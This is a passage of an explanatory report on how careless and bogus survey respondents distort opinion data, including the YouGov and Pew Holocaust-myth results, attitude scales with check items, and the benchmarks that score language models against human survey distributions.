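| Always agree | 100% | 18% |
| Agree half the time | 50% | 36% |
| Pick one of the five options at random | 40% | 46% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how many of YouGov's young respondents were careless. The last figure is close to the half that Rivers would have excluded, but someone who fails YouGov's checks may still have answered this question sincerely.

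People clicking the first box in a hurry can explain at most 8 of the 20 points of agreement among under-30s. Marshall suggests that this happened, and that the first box was, as far as he could tell, "strongly agree". Haste is plausible because the item came after 107 other questions. But according to AllSides' *Poll* (2023), 8% of the under-30s agreed strongly and 12% "tended to agree".

The abortion result is harder to explain. If 18% of the young respondents were careless and all of them chose an anti-abortion answer, opposition would rise from 23% to only 37%. For opposition to reach 48%, at least 32% of respondents would have to be careless, or 93% if careless respondents split evenly between the two sides. So either careless respondents leaned heavily towards the restrictive answers or YouGov's young respondents also differed from Pew's in some other way.

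Careless respondents lean in particular directions on some questions. Pew Research Center's earlier study, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), found that people who gave several nonsensical answers to open questions approved of almost anything. Of those who approved of President Trump's performance, 86% also approved of the 2010 health care law, Obamacare, compared with 12% of Trump approvers in the samples that Pew recruited by address. A habit of answering positively would raise agreement with the Holocaust statement, but it would not obviously raise opposition to abortion.

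The same study found that bogus respondents made up 5% of opt-in panels on average. In a sample of 1,500, that is about 75 people, roughly the same number as 36% of the 206 young respondents. A 5% share can therefore be enough to cause a 17-point error in one age group if most of the bogus respondents say they belong to it.

### Careless answers about age and ethnicity

Respondents can also be careless when they report their own age and ethnicity. Kennedy notes that Pew's question about Hispanic origin had two options, yes and no, so anyone who says yes to everything is recorded as Hispanic. For age, the benchmarking survey used a drop-down list of birth years with the most recent at the top, so people had to scroll further to report being 70 than to report being 25. Among opt-in respondents who gave their age as 65 or over, fewer than 1% said yes to ten or more questions. Some people may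 also choose an identity that they expect will get them through the screening questions.

Pew's researchers therefore warn against concluding that young or Hispanic people are less honest. Elliott (2024), commenting on their work, considers deliberate misreporting of demographic characteristics its new finding.

Misreported ages also defeat weighting, the usual correction for an opt-in sample. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on age, race and other characteristics, as YouGov did in December 2023. But weighting takes each person's stated age as true. If a sample has too few young people, the weights increase the influence of everyone who claims to be young, including those who are not. The main argument Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024) make to statisticians in *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents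 are answering* is that corrections for who takes part cannot work unless measurement error is small.

### False and hidden differences between groups

Let two groups, A and B, have true agreement rates p_A and p_B. If both have the same careless share ε, and careless people in both answer alike, the careless part cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

q_A − q_B = (1 − ε)(p_A − p_B)

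If the same share ε of two groups answers carelessly, and in the same way, the recorded difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by 1 − ε. For example, if 60% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement, and a fifth of each group answers carelessly, the 40-point gap shrinks to 32. Equal carelessness can make groups look more alike than they are, but it cannot create a difference between groups that hold the same views.

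Unequal carelessness can. If both groups have the same true rate p, the recorded gap is

q_A − q_B = (ε_A − ε_B)(c − p)

If 3% of people in each of two groups truly agree with a statement, careless answers in only one group can make their opinions look different. If 36% of the first group answer carelessly and agree half the time, the survey records 20% agreement in that group and 3% in the other, a 17-point difference even though the groups hold the same opinions.

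Unequal carelessness can reverse a real difference. In Kennedy's figures for military service, government benchmarks show that 4% of adults aged 18 to 34 have served, compared with 14% of those aged 55 and over. The probability panels overstated both, at 7% and 17%, but kept the order. The opt-in samples reversed it, with 27% for the younger group and 17% for the older.

A false age gap can also distort other comparisons. Marshall found it surprising that Democrats in the December poll were twice as likely as Republicans to call the Holocaust a myth. If the careless respondents mostly claimed to be young, and young respondents more often called themselves Democrats, the false age gap would explain part of the party gap.

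### A model asked to answer as a young American

Researchers who test whether a model can represent a particular group need a reference distribution for that group, such as the answers of adults aged 18 to 29. Suppose a model, when told to answer as an American of a given age, agrees that the Holocaust is a myth 3% of the time at every age. Against Pew's data it would be exactly right. Against the opt-in poll, whose results by age Marshall reproduces, it would do well for older adults and badly for the young:

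| Age group | Recorded agreement in the opt-in poll | Apparent error of the 3% model |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 17 points |
| 30–44 | 8% | 5 points |
| 45–64 | 2% | 1 point |
| 65 and over | 0% | 3 points |

A researcher could reasonably read this table as evidence that the model fails to represent young people. A model that attributed Holocaust denial to a fifth of them would score better, and training on such data would push a model towards that slander. The careless answers need not have come from young people.

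If both groups had the same share of careless respondents, the survey would mislead in the opposite direction. In the example where 60% and 20% agree, it records a 32-point gap, so a model that reproduces the true 40-point gap would seem to exaggerate the difference and might appear to be stereotyping. These conclusions come from arithmetic, not from a test that scored a model against both surveys.

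### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Pew inferred careless answering in the December poll from the gap between two sets of totals, which it interpreted in light of its earlier studies. The surveys also took place six weeks apart, and one sampled citizens while the other sampled all adults. Judging by Marshall's count of the questions, YouGov's respondents were probably more tired when they reached the item.

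Fewer than 1% of YouGov's respondents aged 65 and over agreed with the statement, compared with Pew's 3%. Extra careless answers in the opt-in panel cannot explain a lower figure, so the panels probably differ in some other way. One possible explanation is that Pew's 3% contains some noise. If nobody sincerely held the view and careless respondents agreed half the time, 6% of respondents would have to answer carelessly to produce 3% agreement. Pew found only 1% bogus respondents in address-recruited panels, so noise may account for only part of the 3%.

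Pew's researchers also criticise the question. People who are unsure or confused tend to agree with statements, the word "myth" is ambiguous, and some respondents may give a provocative answer because the subject is so sensitive. These problems also affect sincere respondents. Because Pew used the same wording as YouGov, they cannot by themselves explain the gap between the two surveys, but they may have widened it if YouGov's respondents were paying less attention.

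The political scientist John Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, disputes the conclusion that opt-in polls are worthless. He notes that they were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov is among the better firms. He recommends caution about any single finding that depends on a small subgroup and a controversial topic. Kennedy's lecture includes an example that supports his view of opt-in polls. The benchmark for adults with a retirement savings account is 33%, and the opt-in samples' estimate of 46% was closer than the probability panels' 51%.

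Sides is right about polls in general, but a reference distribution for a demographic group consists entirely of subgroup figures, and their quality can be uneven. Against Pew's benchmarks, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over and 11.2 points for those under 30. The probability panels were off by an average of less than 4 points for the under-30s.

Real differences between generations still appear in probability samples. In the January 2024 survey, young adults were less likely than older ones to say that Israel has the right to exist, in line with other rigorous polling.

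### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Pew's comparison for the Holocaust question. In late 2025, an online survey of 1,000 people in Ireland found that almost 10% of younger adults believed the Holocaust was a myth, according to EJP's *Half of Irish adults unaware 6 million Jews died in Holocaust*. Without a probability sample of the same population for comparison, it is unclear whether the figure reflects sincere denial, carelessness or both.

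The Yale Youth Poll surveyed over 3,400 American voters in March 2026 and showed them three antisemitic statements. According to Jewish Insider's *New Yale Youth Poll finds younger voters hold decidedly more antisemitic beliefs* (2026), 10% of voters aged 18 to 34 agreed with all three, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. Agreement with all three could come from committed antisemites or from people who agree with every statement in a survey.

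The Pew Research Center (2026) tested ways of removing bogus respondents, using a November 2024 opt-in survey of 11,114 adults. It judged each method by how much indiscriminate agreement remained, the quality of written answers, and whether the order of the options still affected people's choices. For respondents who gave their names, it also looked for a match in a file of registered voters. This provided an outside check on identity that the Holocaust comparison lacked, but people who invent an age to earn rewards may be the least willing to give a real name.

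## Identical answers down the page in an attitude questionnaire

When someone agrees that "The Holocaust is a myth", a pollster can't tell whether that person would also have agreed with the opposite statement. Psychologists often can, because they measure one attitude with several items and word some of them in the opposite direction. Before adding up the answers, they reverse the scores on those items, so on a five-point scale a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2.

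### Ticking 4 all the way down

In a hypothetical four-item scale about honesty, 1 is "strongly disagree" and 5 is "strongly agree". An honest person who reads the items gives the answers in the second column. A straight-liner ticks 4 for every item.

| Item | Attentive answer | Straight-liner's answer | Straight-liner's score after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should keep their promises | 5 | 4 | 4 |
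| It is wrong to cheat a friend | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| It is fine to break a promise when it suits you | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| There is nothing wrong with cheating a friend | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average after flipping | 5 | | 3 |

Someone who ticks "agree" for all four items has agreed both that people should keep promises and that breaking them is fine. Their average score is 3, the midpoint, because two items are scored as the number ticked and the other two as 6 minus that number. Ticking any other number throughout gives the same average, so someone who ticks only 1s or only 5s also looks undecided about honesty.

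Suppose that 90 people in a sample of 100 are attentive. On each item, 81 of them choose the honest end of the scale and the other nine choose the option next to it. The remaining ten people tick 4 throughout. On the promise-keeping item, they don't stand out, because everybody agrees, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.15. On the promise-breaking item, they are the only people who agree, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.84. Ticking 4 throughout therefore produces false dissent only where most people disagree with the statement.

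Straight-lining can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Psychologists often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that is near 1 when answers to the items rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the attentive people's small departures from the extreme answers are unrelated across items, their alpha is 0. Including the ten straight-liners raises it to 0.85, a good score, because those ten score lower than almost everyone else on all four flipped items.

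Identical answers strengthen the correlations between items, whereas random answers usually weaken them, as Kam (2019) explains in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*. He asked 436 students in Shanghai to rate their own and their roommates' personalities on 60 items, about half of them reverse-worded. He counted 377 students as careful because they followed at least three of five instructions to tick a particular box. When he analysed everyone together, the items about honesty did not form a distinct trait. Including careless people also raised the correlations between traits that are supposed to be unrelated.

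Welz and Alfons point out that long runs of identical answers are unexpected, and therefore suspicious, in a survey that mixes positively and negatively worded items. Without reverse-worded items, such runs are much weaker evidence of carelessness, because someone who ticks 4 for nine statements that all favour the same cause may favour it.

### Removing 126 students from a Turkish survey

In their classroom study, Ertuna and colleagues ran their analyses with and without the 126 students who failed a check item that required the answer "neutral". The scale measured awareness of sustainable development, and six of its 36 items were reverse-worded. Of the 126 students, 122 had ticked "agree" or "strongly agree". Random answers would have fallen across all four wrong options, so these were mostly students who agreed without reading. Few can have given the same answer to all 65 items in the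 booklet, since their longest run of identical answers averaged 15, compared with 9 for the other students. Anyone who ticked "neutral" all the way down passed the check.

| Measure | All 1,112 students | The 986 who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, whole scale | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| Alpha, economy items (3 of 13 reverse-worded) | 0.697 | 0.770 |
| Alpha, environment items (3 of 14 reverse-worded) | 0.784 | 0.843 |
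| Alpha, society items (none reverse-worded) | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| Model fit (CFI, where 1 is perfect) | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| Average loading | 0.533 | 0.573 |
| Correlation with sense of social responsibility | 0.351 | 0.376 |
| Correlation with felt duty to volunteer | 0.288 | 0.321 |

A loading is the strength of the link between an item and the attitude it is meant to measure. The fit index, CFI, shows how well a model with three related attitudes reproduces the correlations in the data.

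Most of these changes are small. The fit index rose by 0.013, enough to pass the conventional threshold of 0.90, but another common index, RMSEA, got slightly worse (0.046 to 0.047). Neither correlation changed by more than chance could explain. When Ertuna and colleagues used a broader definition of carelessness, which also caught long runs and inconsistent answers and flagged 155 people, the correlation with social responsibility did not rise. The clearest gains are in the reliability of the two groups of items that include reverse-worded ones. Reliability fell slightly for the society items, as Kam's account would predict if the careless students were giving similar answers to every item.

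Including the careless students also barely changed the total score, lowering it by a quarter of a point on a scale from 36 to 180. This small change was the net result of larger shifts in opposite directions. The six reverse-worded items moved by between 0.08 and 0.15 points each, compared with an average of 0.03 across all 36 items. If the careless students agreed with the reverse-worded items, as they did with the instruction, their scores on those items fell once the scoring was reversed, and together the six items took about 0.71 points off the total. The other 30 items must then have added about 0.46. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that carelessness did no harm, but the distortion is a bigger problem for anyone using answers to single items, as people who compare language models with surveys do.

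The 0.15-point difference looks small because it is averaged over all the students, and only 11.33% of them were careless. Dividing 0.15 by 0.1133 gives a gap of about 1.3 points between the careless and attentive students' averages on that item, on a scale four points long.

Ertuna and colleagues ranked the items by the total change in each item's mean, loading and correlation with the rest of the scale. The six reverse-worded items ranked fifth to tenth, behind four ordinary items, mostly because their means had shifted. Item 27 ranked first, and they tentatively suggest that inattention carried over from the check, which was item 26. That can't explain items 3 and 4, which ranked next.

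Removing the careless students raised the loadings of these three items by about 0.3 to 0.4 but changed the items' means by only 0.05. Careless answers from 1 to 5 by a tenth of the sample would be unlikely to cause that pattern, but a typing error easily could. The students answered on paper, and a single 5 entered as 55 would raise the mean of 1,112 answers by 0.045 and add more than 2 to the variance. This is a guess, but the data are in a public repository, so it would be easy to check.

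Removing the careless students also raised the number of significant differences between year groups from two to four, although year of study still explained very little of the variance in scores (1.6%, up from 1.1%). The gap between men and women stayed about the same.

It is also uncertain how many of the 126 were careless. Ertuna and colleagues cite a study in which about 61% of the people who failed this kind of item said they had noticed it. Some may have misunderstood the instruction or refused to follow it.

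### When careless answers narrow the spread

In the promise-breaking example, careless answers made opinion look more divided than it was, but they can also make it look less divided. Suppose attentive respondents to a five-point item split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If a tenth of the sample ticks 3 throughout, the survey overstates the middle share at 46%, the variance falls from 1.2 to 1.08, and the entropy falls from 2.12 to 2.03 bits. A check that tells people to choose "neutral" would miss these careless respondents because they tick it anyway.

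Random answers can also narrow a distribution. In the population split evenly between 1 and 5, the variance fell from 4.0 to 3.8 when a tenth of the answers were random, but the entropy rose from 1.00 to 1.36 bits. Each extreme now has 47% of the answers, and the three options in between, which nobody sincerely chose, have 2% each. Some answers moved closer to the average, which lowered the variance, but the answers also cover more options, which raised the entropy. Whether opinion has become "more spread" therefore depends on which measure the researcher picked.

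Random answers over five options have a variance of 2. When the average attentive answer is at the midpoint, random answers raise any variance below 2 and lower any variance above it, by the variance formula given earlier. Across a whole questionnaire, they tend to make items on which people agree look more divided than they are, and the most divided items look less divided.

Random answers can hide real polarisation. If their share rose from 5% to 15% between two rounds of a survey, the variance of the evenly split item would fall from 3.9 to 3.7, and a reader might report that the two sides had moved closer when nobody had changed their mind. Random answers would also affect how a language model scores against the data. If 10% of answers were random, a model that divided its answers equally between the two extremes, exactly as attentive people do, would be at a total variation distance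 of 0.06 from the recorded shares.

The spread of scale scores can also narrow when people overlook reverse wording. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an invented ten-item scale, scored from 10 to 40, with half the items negatively worded. If two people with true scores of 14 and 36 both answer the negatively worded items as if they were positively worded, both score 25.

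Nieto and colleagues also separate carelessness from acquiescence. A careless person never takes in the statement, whereas an acquiescent person reads it and then leans towards agreeing. In their example, acquiescence gives scores of 24 and 26, almost the same result, and they note that the two can be impossible to tell apart in practice. Acquiescence is not careless responding under the definition used here.

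### Check items in a moral questionnaire

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), one of the best-known questionnaires about morality, includes two items that check for careless answers. It is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The questionnaire measures each concern with six items, which people answer on scales from 0 to 5. In one half they rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and in the other how far they agree with statements. The two check items do not count towards the scores. One asks how relevant it is "whether or not someone was good at math", and the other is the statement "It is better to do good than to do bad".

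Each concern's score is the sum of six answers, none of them reverse-scored, so someone who ticks 4 throughout gets 24 out of 30 on every concern rather than a midpoint score. In the questionnaire's notes, the average politically moderate American scores 20.2 for care and 12.6 for purity. If a tenth of a sample of such people ticked 4 throughout, the average would rise by about 0.4 points for care and 1.1 for purity.

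A straight-liner's answers can also resemble a conservative's. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) found that liberals averaged 3.7 on care and fairness but only 1.8 on loyalty, authority and purity, whereas conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9. Someone who ticks 3 throughout averages 3.0 on both, which is much closer to the conservative scores than the liberal ones. Including straight-liners in a reference distribution would make any group appear to value the five concerns more equally than it does.

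An attentive person should give the maths item a low rating and the "do good" item a high one. If an answer in the upper half of the scale fails the maths item and one in the lower half fails the "do good" item, a straight-liner fails exactly one of them, whichever box they tick. Excluding people who fail either item therefore removes all the straight-liners, while excluding only those who fail both removes none. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* used the second rule, removing 11 people and keeping 301.

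Other studies have removed many more. Jansson and Strimling recruited paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and dropped anyone who called maths even slightly relevant or who did not at least moderately agree that doing good is better. This strict standard removed almost 20% of their sample, cutting it from 466 people to 375. *Remapping the foundations of morality* dropped about 10% of its British volunteers, leaving 2,039 of 2,271.

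The maths item also seems to flag some people who mean their answers. In a study of 1,076 British participants, Mobayed and Sanders (2022), in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, found that 159 failed the maths item, 18 failed the "do good" item and eight failed both. If the 159 had answered at random, about half (80) would also have disagreed that it is better to do good. So most of them were either ticking high numbers out of habit or giving a considered answer.

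Two people facing disqualification objected, and Mobayed and Sanders partly agreed with them. Someone who believes that the right action is the one with the best total consequences might reasonably think that arithmetic helps. Mobayed and Sanders therefore kept people who had failed only the maths item, unless they had finished in under four minutes. That is a sensible compromise, although straight-liners who took longer would get through.

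In two studies, including the people who failed a check made little difference to the findings. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* excluded 77 of 2,212 visitors to a research website for giving a check item a high rating, and removing them did not significantly alter any result. Jansson and Strimling, who tested whether moral arguments change people's opinions, also got similar results with everyone included, except for one unexpected association between changes of opinion and support for loyalty, authority and purity. It came from the people who rated maths as morally relevant. Jansson and Strimling suggest that these people tend to give higher answers to everything, which matters most on items that others rate low.

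However, these tests cover averages and associations, and nobody appears to have published the share of people choosing each answer to each item, with and without those who fail. An unchanged average can be a poor guide to the items behind it, as with Ertuna and colleagues' total score. If Jansson and Strimling's explanation is right, the most affected items would be those about loyalty, authority and purity, which liberals tend to rate low.

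## Opinion surveys used to score language models

When researchers score a language model against a survey, careless human answers become part of the standard. How much that matters depends on how the researchers read the model's answers and measure their distance from the human ones.

### How researchers read a model's answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. To survey a model, researchers show it a question with lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:", and read the probabilities that the next token is "A", "B", "C" and so on. Some probability goes to other tokens, so they divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. *Speak vs. Know* illustrates this with the World Values Survey question "How important is family in your life?", where a model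 might give 21% to "very important", 65% to "rather important", 10% to "not very important" and 4% to "not at all important". Researchers then treat these percentages as if they were the shares of a population choosing each answer.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made the method standard and introduced OpinionQA. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), it used 1,498 Pew survey questions to test how well nine models reproduced the answers of American demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys.

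The share of a model's answers that goes to each survey option depends on how researchers measure it. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods: reading the model's token probabilities, having it write a sequence of 30 answers as if drawing people from a given group, and asking it to state the percentages it expects. In a preliminary test, the researchers told models the odds of a biased coin and asked for a simulated flip. The token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" were far from those odds, while the written sequences and stated percentages were much closer. On questions from the World Values Survey, *Speak vs. Know* found that the most likely answer by token probability matched the most likely answer by stated percentage only 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

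*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of models and Asian public opinion, assigns probability 1 to the option each respondent chose and 0 to the others. It then averages these probabilities using the survey's demographic weights, so a careless answer counts in full.

### Three measures of distance

Meister and colleagues measure how far a model's answer shares are from the human shares using the total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options. Shifting 10% of the human answers from "never" to "rarely" gives the same distance as shifting them from "never" to "always".

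Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, which does take account of order. If each answer share were a pile of earth, the distance would be the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, and moving earth across two options would take twice as much work as moving it across one. For ordered options, this equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of cumulative shares (the share choosing option 1, the share choosing 1 or 2, and so on). With *n* options the largest possible value is *n* − 1, so their alignment score is

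alignment = 1 − W / (*n* − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance and 1 is a perfect match.

Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also ignores the order of the answer options. It compares each set of shares with the average of the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between corresponding shares. The distance is the square root of the average of the two results. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1.

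Later papers use more than one of these measures. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses total variation for unordered options and Wasserstein for ordered ones. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein, Jensen–Shannon, and an equal mixture of the two.

### The penalty for matching attentive people

All of these distances are zero only when the two sets of shares are identical, so a model that gives the attentive shares p loses points against the recorded shares q. The mixture formula gives the size of the loss:

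TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − (1 − ε)pᵢ − εcᵢ| = ε · ½ Σ |pᵢ − cᵢ| = ε · TV(p, c)

The penalty is the careless share ε multiplied by the total variation distance (TV) between attentive and careless answers. On the animal-cruelty question, the distance between attentive answers and evenly spread careless answers is 0.70, so 10% careless answers give a perfect model a penalty of 0.07. The distance never exceeds 1, so the penalty never exceeds ε.

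The same rule holds for the Wasserstein distance, because cumulative shares mix in the same proportions. It does not hold for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is more sensitive to small amounts of noise on rare options. On the animal-cruelty question, 10% noise produces 16% of the Jensen–Shannon distance between attentive and careless answers.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose researchers score three models on this question. Model A gives the exact attentive shares of 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Model B gives the recorded shares, including the noise. Model C gives 0.80, 0.08, 0.05, 0.035 and 0.035, so it overstates every kind of dissent.

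Model B scores perfectly on every measure, although it is 0.07 away from the answer shares of attentive respondents.

| Distance (lower is better) | Model A to recorded shares | Model C to recorded shares | Model C to attentive shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| Wasserstein, divided by 4 | 0.046 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.103 | 0.036 | 0.136 |

Model C scores better than model A on all three, even though A exactly matches the answers of the people who read the question. Model C benefits because its error resembles the noise, so its shares are almost what a survey would record if a seventh of the answers were careless. A model that erred in the other direction, giving 95% to "never" and halving each of the other attentive shares, would be only 0.05 from the attentive shares, half as far as model C, but 0.12 from the recorded ones.

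The reversal happens only when the careless share, ε, is above about 7%. Model A's total variation distance from the recorded shares is 0.7ε. Model C's is 0.10 without noise and falls by 0.7ε as noise is added, up to a careless share of about 13%. The two distances are equal when 1.4ε = 0.10. The 7% threshold is within Bowling and colleagues' range of 5% to 15%.

### Re-scoring at several careless shares

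Researchers usually do not know ε, but they can check whether a ranking depends on it. They choose a careless share and a pattern of careless answers, solve the mixture formula for the attentive shares,

pᵢ = (qᵢ − εcᵢ) / (1 − ε)

and score the models again against the result. The table does this for the recorded animal-cruelty shares, assuming that careless answers spread evenly.

| Assumed careless share | Implied attentive share for "never" | Distance of model A | Distance of model C |
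|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0% | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 3% | 84.9% | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 5% | 86.3% | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 90.0% | 0 | 0.100 |
| 14.5% | 93.7% | 0.037 | 0.137 |

Model C leads only if the researcher assumes at most about 3% of answers are careless. Removing 3% is enough to change the order because it leaves about 7% of the noise in place, the level at which models A and C tie. The table stops at 14.5%, the most that evenly spread noise could account for in these data.

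The result also depends on the assumed pattern of careless answers. If the careless tenth had all ticked "never", the corrected data would contain more dissent than the recorded data, and model C would lead by 0.013 to 0.089. Researchers who have individual answers can estimate the pattern from people who failed an attention check. Researchers who have access only to published percentages can try several patterns and report whether the order of the models changes. A ranking that holds under all of them is safer than one that assumes, without checking, that ε is zero.

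Some survey results leave little room for careless answers. Meister and colleagues give the example of a GlobalOpinionQA question about whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In Pakistan, 95% of respondents said it was unacceptable, 1% said it was acceptable, 2% said it was not a moral issue and 2% said it depends on the situation. If careless answers were spread evenly over the four options, they could make up at most about 4% of the total, or 6% allowing for rounding. At 4%, a model that matched the attentive Pakistani respondents would score about 0.03 worse. In Britain, where the smallest share is 5%, careless answers could make up as much as 20%, so it is much harder to tell from the data alone how carefully people answered there.

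### What noise could change on a published leaderboard

Meister and colleagues ranked models by the average total variation distance between their answer distributions and those of human groups, over OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set of book ratings. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came closest, at 0.226, when it stated percentages, followed by GPT-4 at 0.229, Llama 3 70B at 0.244 and Claude 3 Haiku at 0.254. A uniform distribution, which gives every option the same share, scored 0.363.

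The uniform score makes it possible to estimate the effect of noise without the individual answers. If careless answers spread evenly and are equally common on every question, they shrink the distance between the human answers and a uniform distribution by a factor of 1 − ε. The penalty for a perfect model is then

0.363 × ε / (1 − ε)

Noise can move any model's score by at most about 0.004 when the careless share is 1%, 0.019 when it is 5% and 0.040 when it is 10%. It can therefore change the gap between two models by at most twice these amounts.

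Opus and GPT-4 are 0.003 apart, so their order could in principle be reversed if less than half a percent of answers were careless. That order was already uncertain, since the confidence interval around each score is about 0.006 either way. Opus and Haiku are 0.028 apart, and reversing their order would take a careless share of nearly 4%. GPT-4 scored 0.550 when the researchers used its token probabilities, which is far worse than its 0.229 for stated percentages and worse than the uniform distribution. Careless answers could explain that gap only if they made up more than 30% of the data. They therefore don't undermine the finding that models describe human opinion better than their token probabilities reproduce it.

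These are the smallest careless shares that could produce a reversal. A reversal also requires the models' errors to line up with the noise, as model C's do, and the published averages are not enough to determine whether they do. Noise also could not explain most of the models' overall error, because even with 10% careless answers, a perfect model would score about 0.04, far below 0.226.

Models may also learn the noise in survey data. When Meister and colleagues showed models a group's actual answer shares on the five most similar questions, every model except GPT-3.5 predicted the next question better. Those shares include any careless answers in the survey, so a model could learn from them roughly how many people choose absurd options and predict a similar number for the next question. Some developers also train models to match distributions. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of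 Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes a training method that draws on more than 40 datasets and improves distributional alignment. If some of those datasets contain careless answers, so does the training target. No published test appears to have separated learning a group's opinions from learning the noise in its answers.

### Near-uniform models and the groups they seem to represent

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, provides the most closely related evidence from actual models. It examines whether a model's apparent closeness to a human group reflects anything about the model.

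"Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models" compares models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people to 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions cover facts such as sex, education, health insurance, employment and income. The paper tests 43 models, from versions of GPT-2 and its contemporaries with around 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and also GPT-4. Some are base models, which have only learned to continue text, and others were further trained to follow instructions.

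With the options in their original order, the spread of a model's answers, measured by entropy, depended on the model's size and hardly at all on the question. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, but nearly all say they have not given birth in the past year. The models' answers to these two questions had similar entropy.

The reason was a preference for the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and every model picked "A" more or less often than an unbiased one would. On some questions, small models chose almost nothing else. The researchers guessed that the preference arose because "A" often begins an English sentence. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I". Using less distinctive letters such as R, S and N weakened the preference for particular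 letters, but the models' answers then depended more on an option's position in the list.

To remove these effects, they averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options, using up to 5,000 orders for the longest questions and up to 50 for OpenAI's models. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question but still usually had higher entropy than the census. On average, the models were closer to a uniform distribution than to the population of the US or any state. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but it was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

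Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then compared the models with different human groups. Each model's apparent alignment with a group rose roughly linearly with the entropy of the group's answers. They found the same pattern with the Pew American Trends Panel questions that Santurkar and colleagues used (about 1,500 questions and 60 American groups) and with the international surveys that Durmus and colleagues used (about 2,300 questions and 60 countries). When models filled in the whole census questionnaire in sequence, a simple classifier could distinguish their answers from real ones with more than 90% accuracy.

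Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with lower-income people, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and poorly aligned with widowed people and people aged 65 and over. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, within each demographic category, the well-aligned groups are those whose answers are spread most evenly across the options, and the poorly aligned groups are those whose answers are spread least evenly. A model with nearly uniform answers would produce this ranking without having learned anything about any of these groups.

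Careless answers would strengthen the effect. If a share ε of a group answers carelessly and spreads its answers evenly, the distance between that group and a uniform model is multiplied by 1 − ε. Suppose the attentive members of three groups have the same distribution of answers to the animal-cruelty question. A model that gives each option 20% is 0.70 away from a group with no careless respondents, 0.63 away from a group with 10% and 0.49 away from a group with 30%, so it appears to represent the least attentive group best. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for the census, is even more sensitive to careless answers. It grows quickly when a model often gives an answer that people rarely give, so adding a little noise to the rare options shrinks it a lot. With 10% careless answers, the uniform model's divergence falls by 36%, from 2.31 to 1.47 bits,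 while the total variation distance falls by 10%.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that a high score can come from the spread of a group's answers alone. Carelessness is one possible source of that spread, especially in opt-in samples, but they did not measure it, and their results don't show that it caused the pattern. High entropy can also come from sincere disagreement. Moderates, for example, may really divide on questions where committed liberals and conservatives each mostly agree among themselves. The differences in entropy between these groups are probably mostly real, because the Pew questions went to a panel recruited by probability sampling, in which Pew found few bogus respondents.

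### Tests of newer models

The 43 models date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent ones do not behave like uniform distributions. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, reports that the uniform distribution has an average total variation distance of 0.348 from human answers, compared with 0.191 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.209 for GPT-4.1 and 0.230 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model run at low effort. These models therefore predict human answers better than a near-uniform model would.

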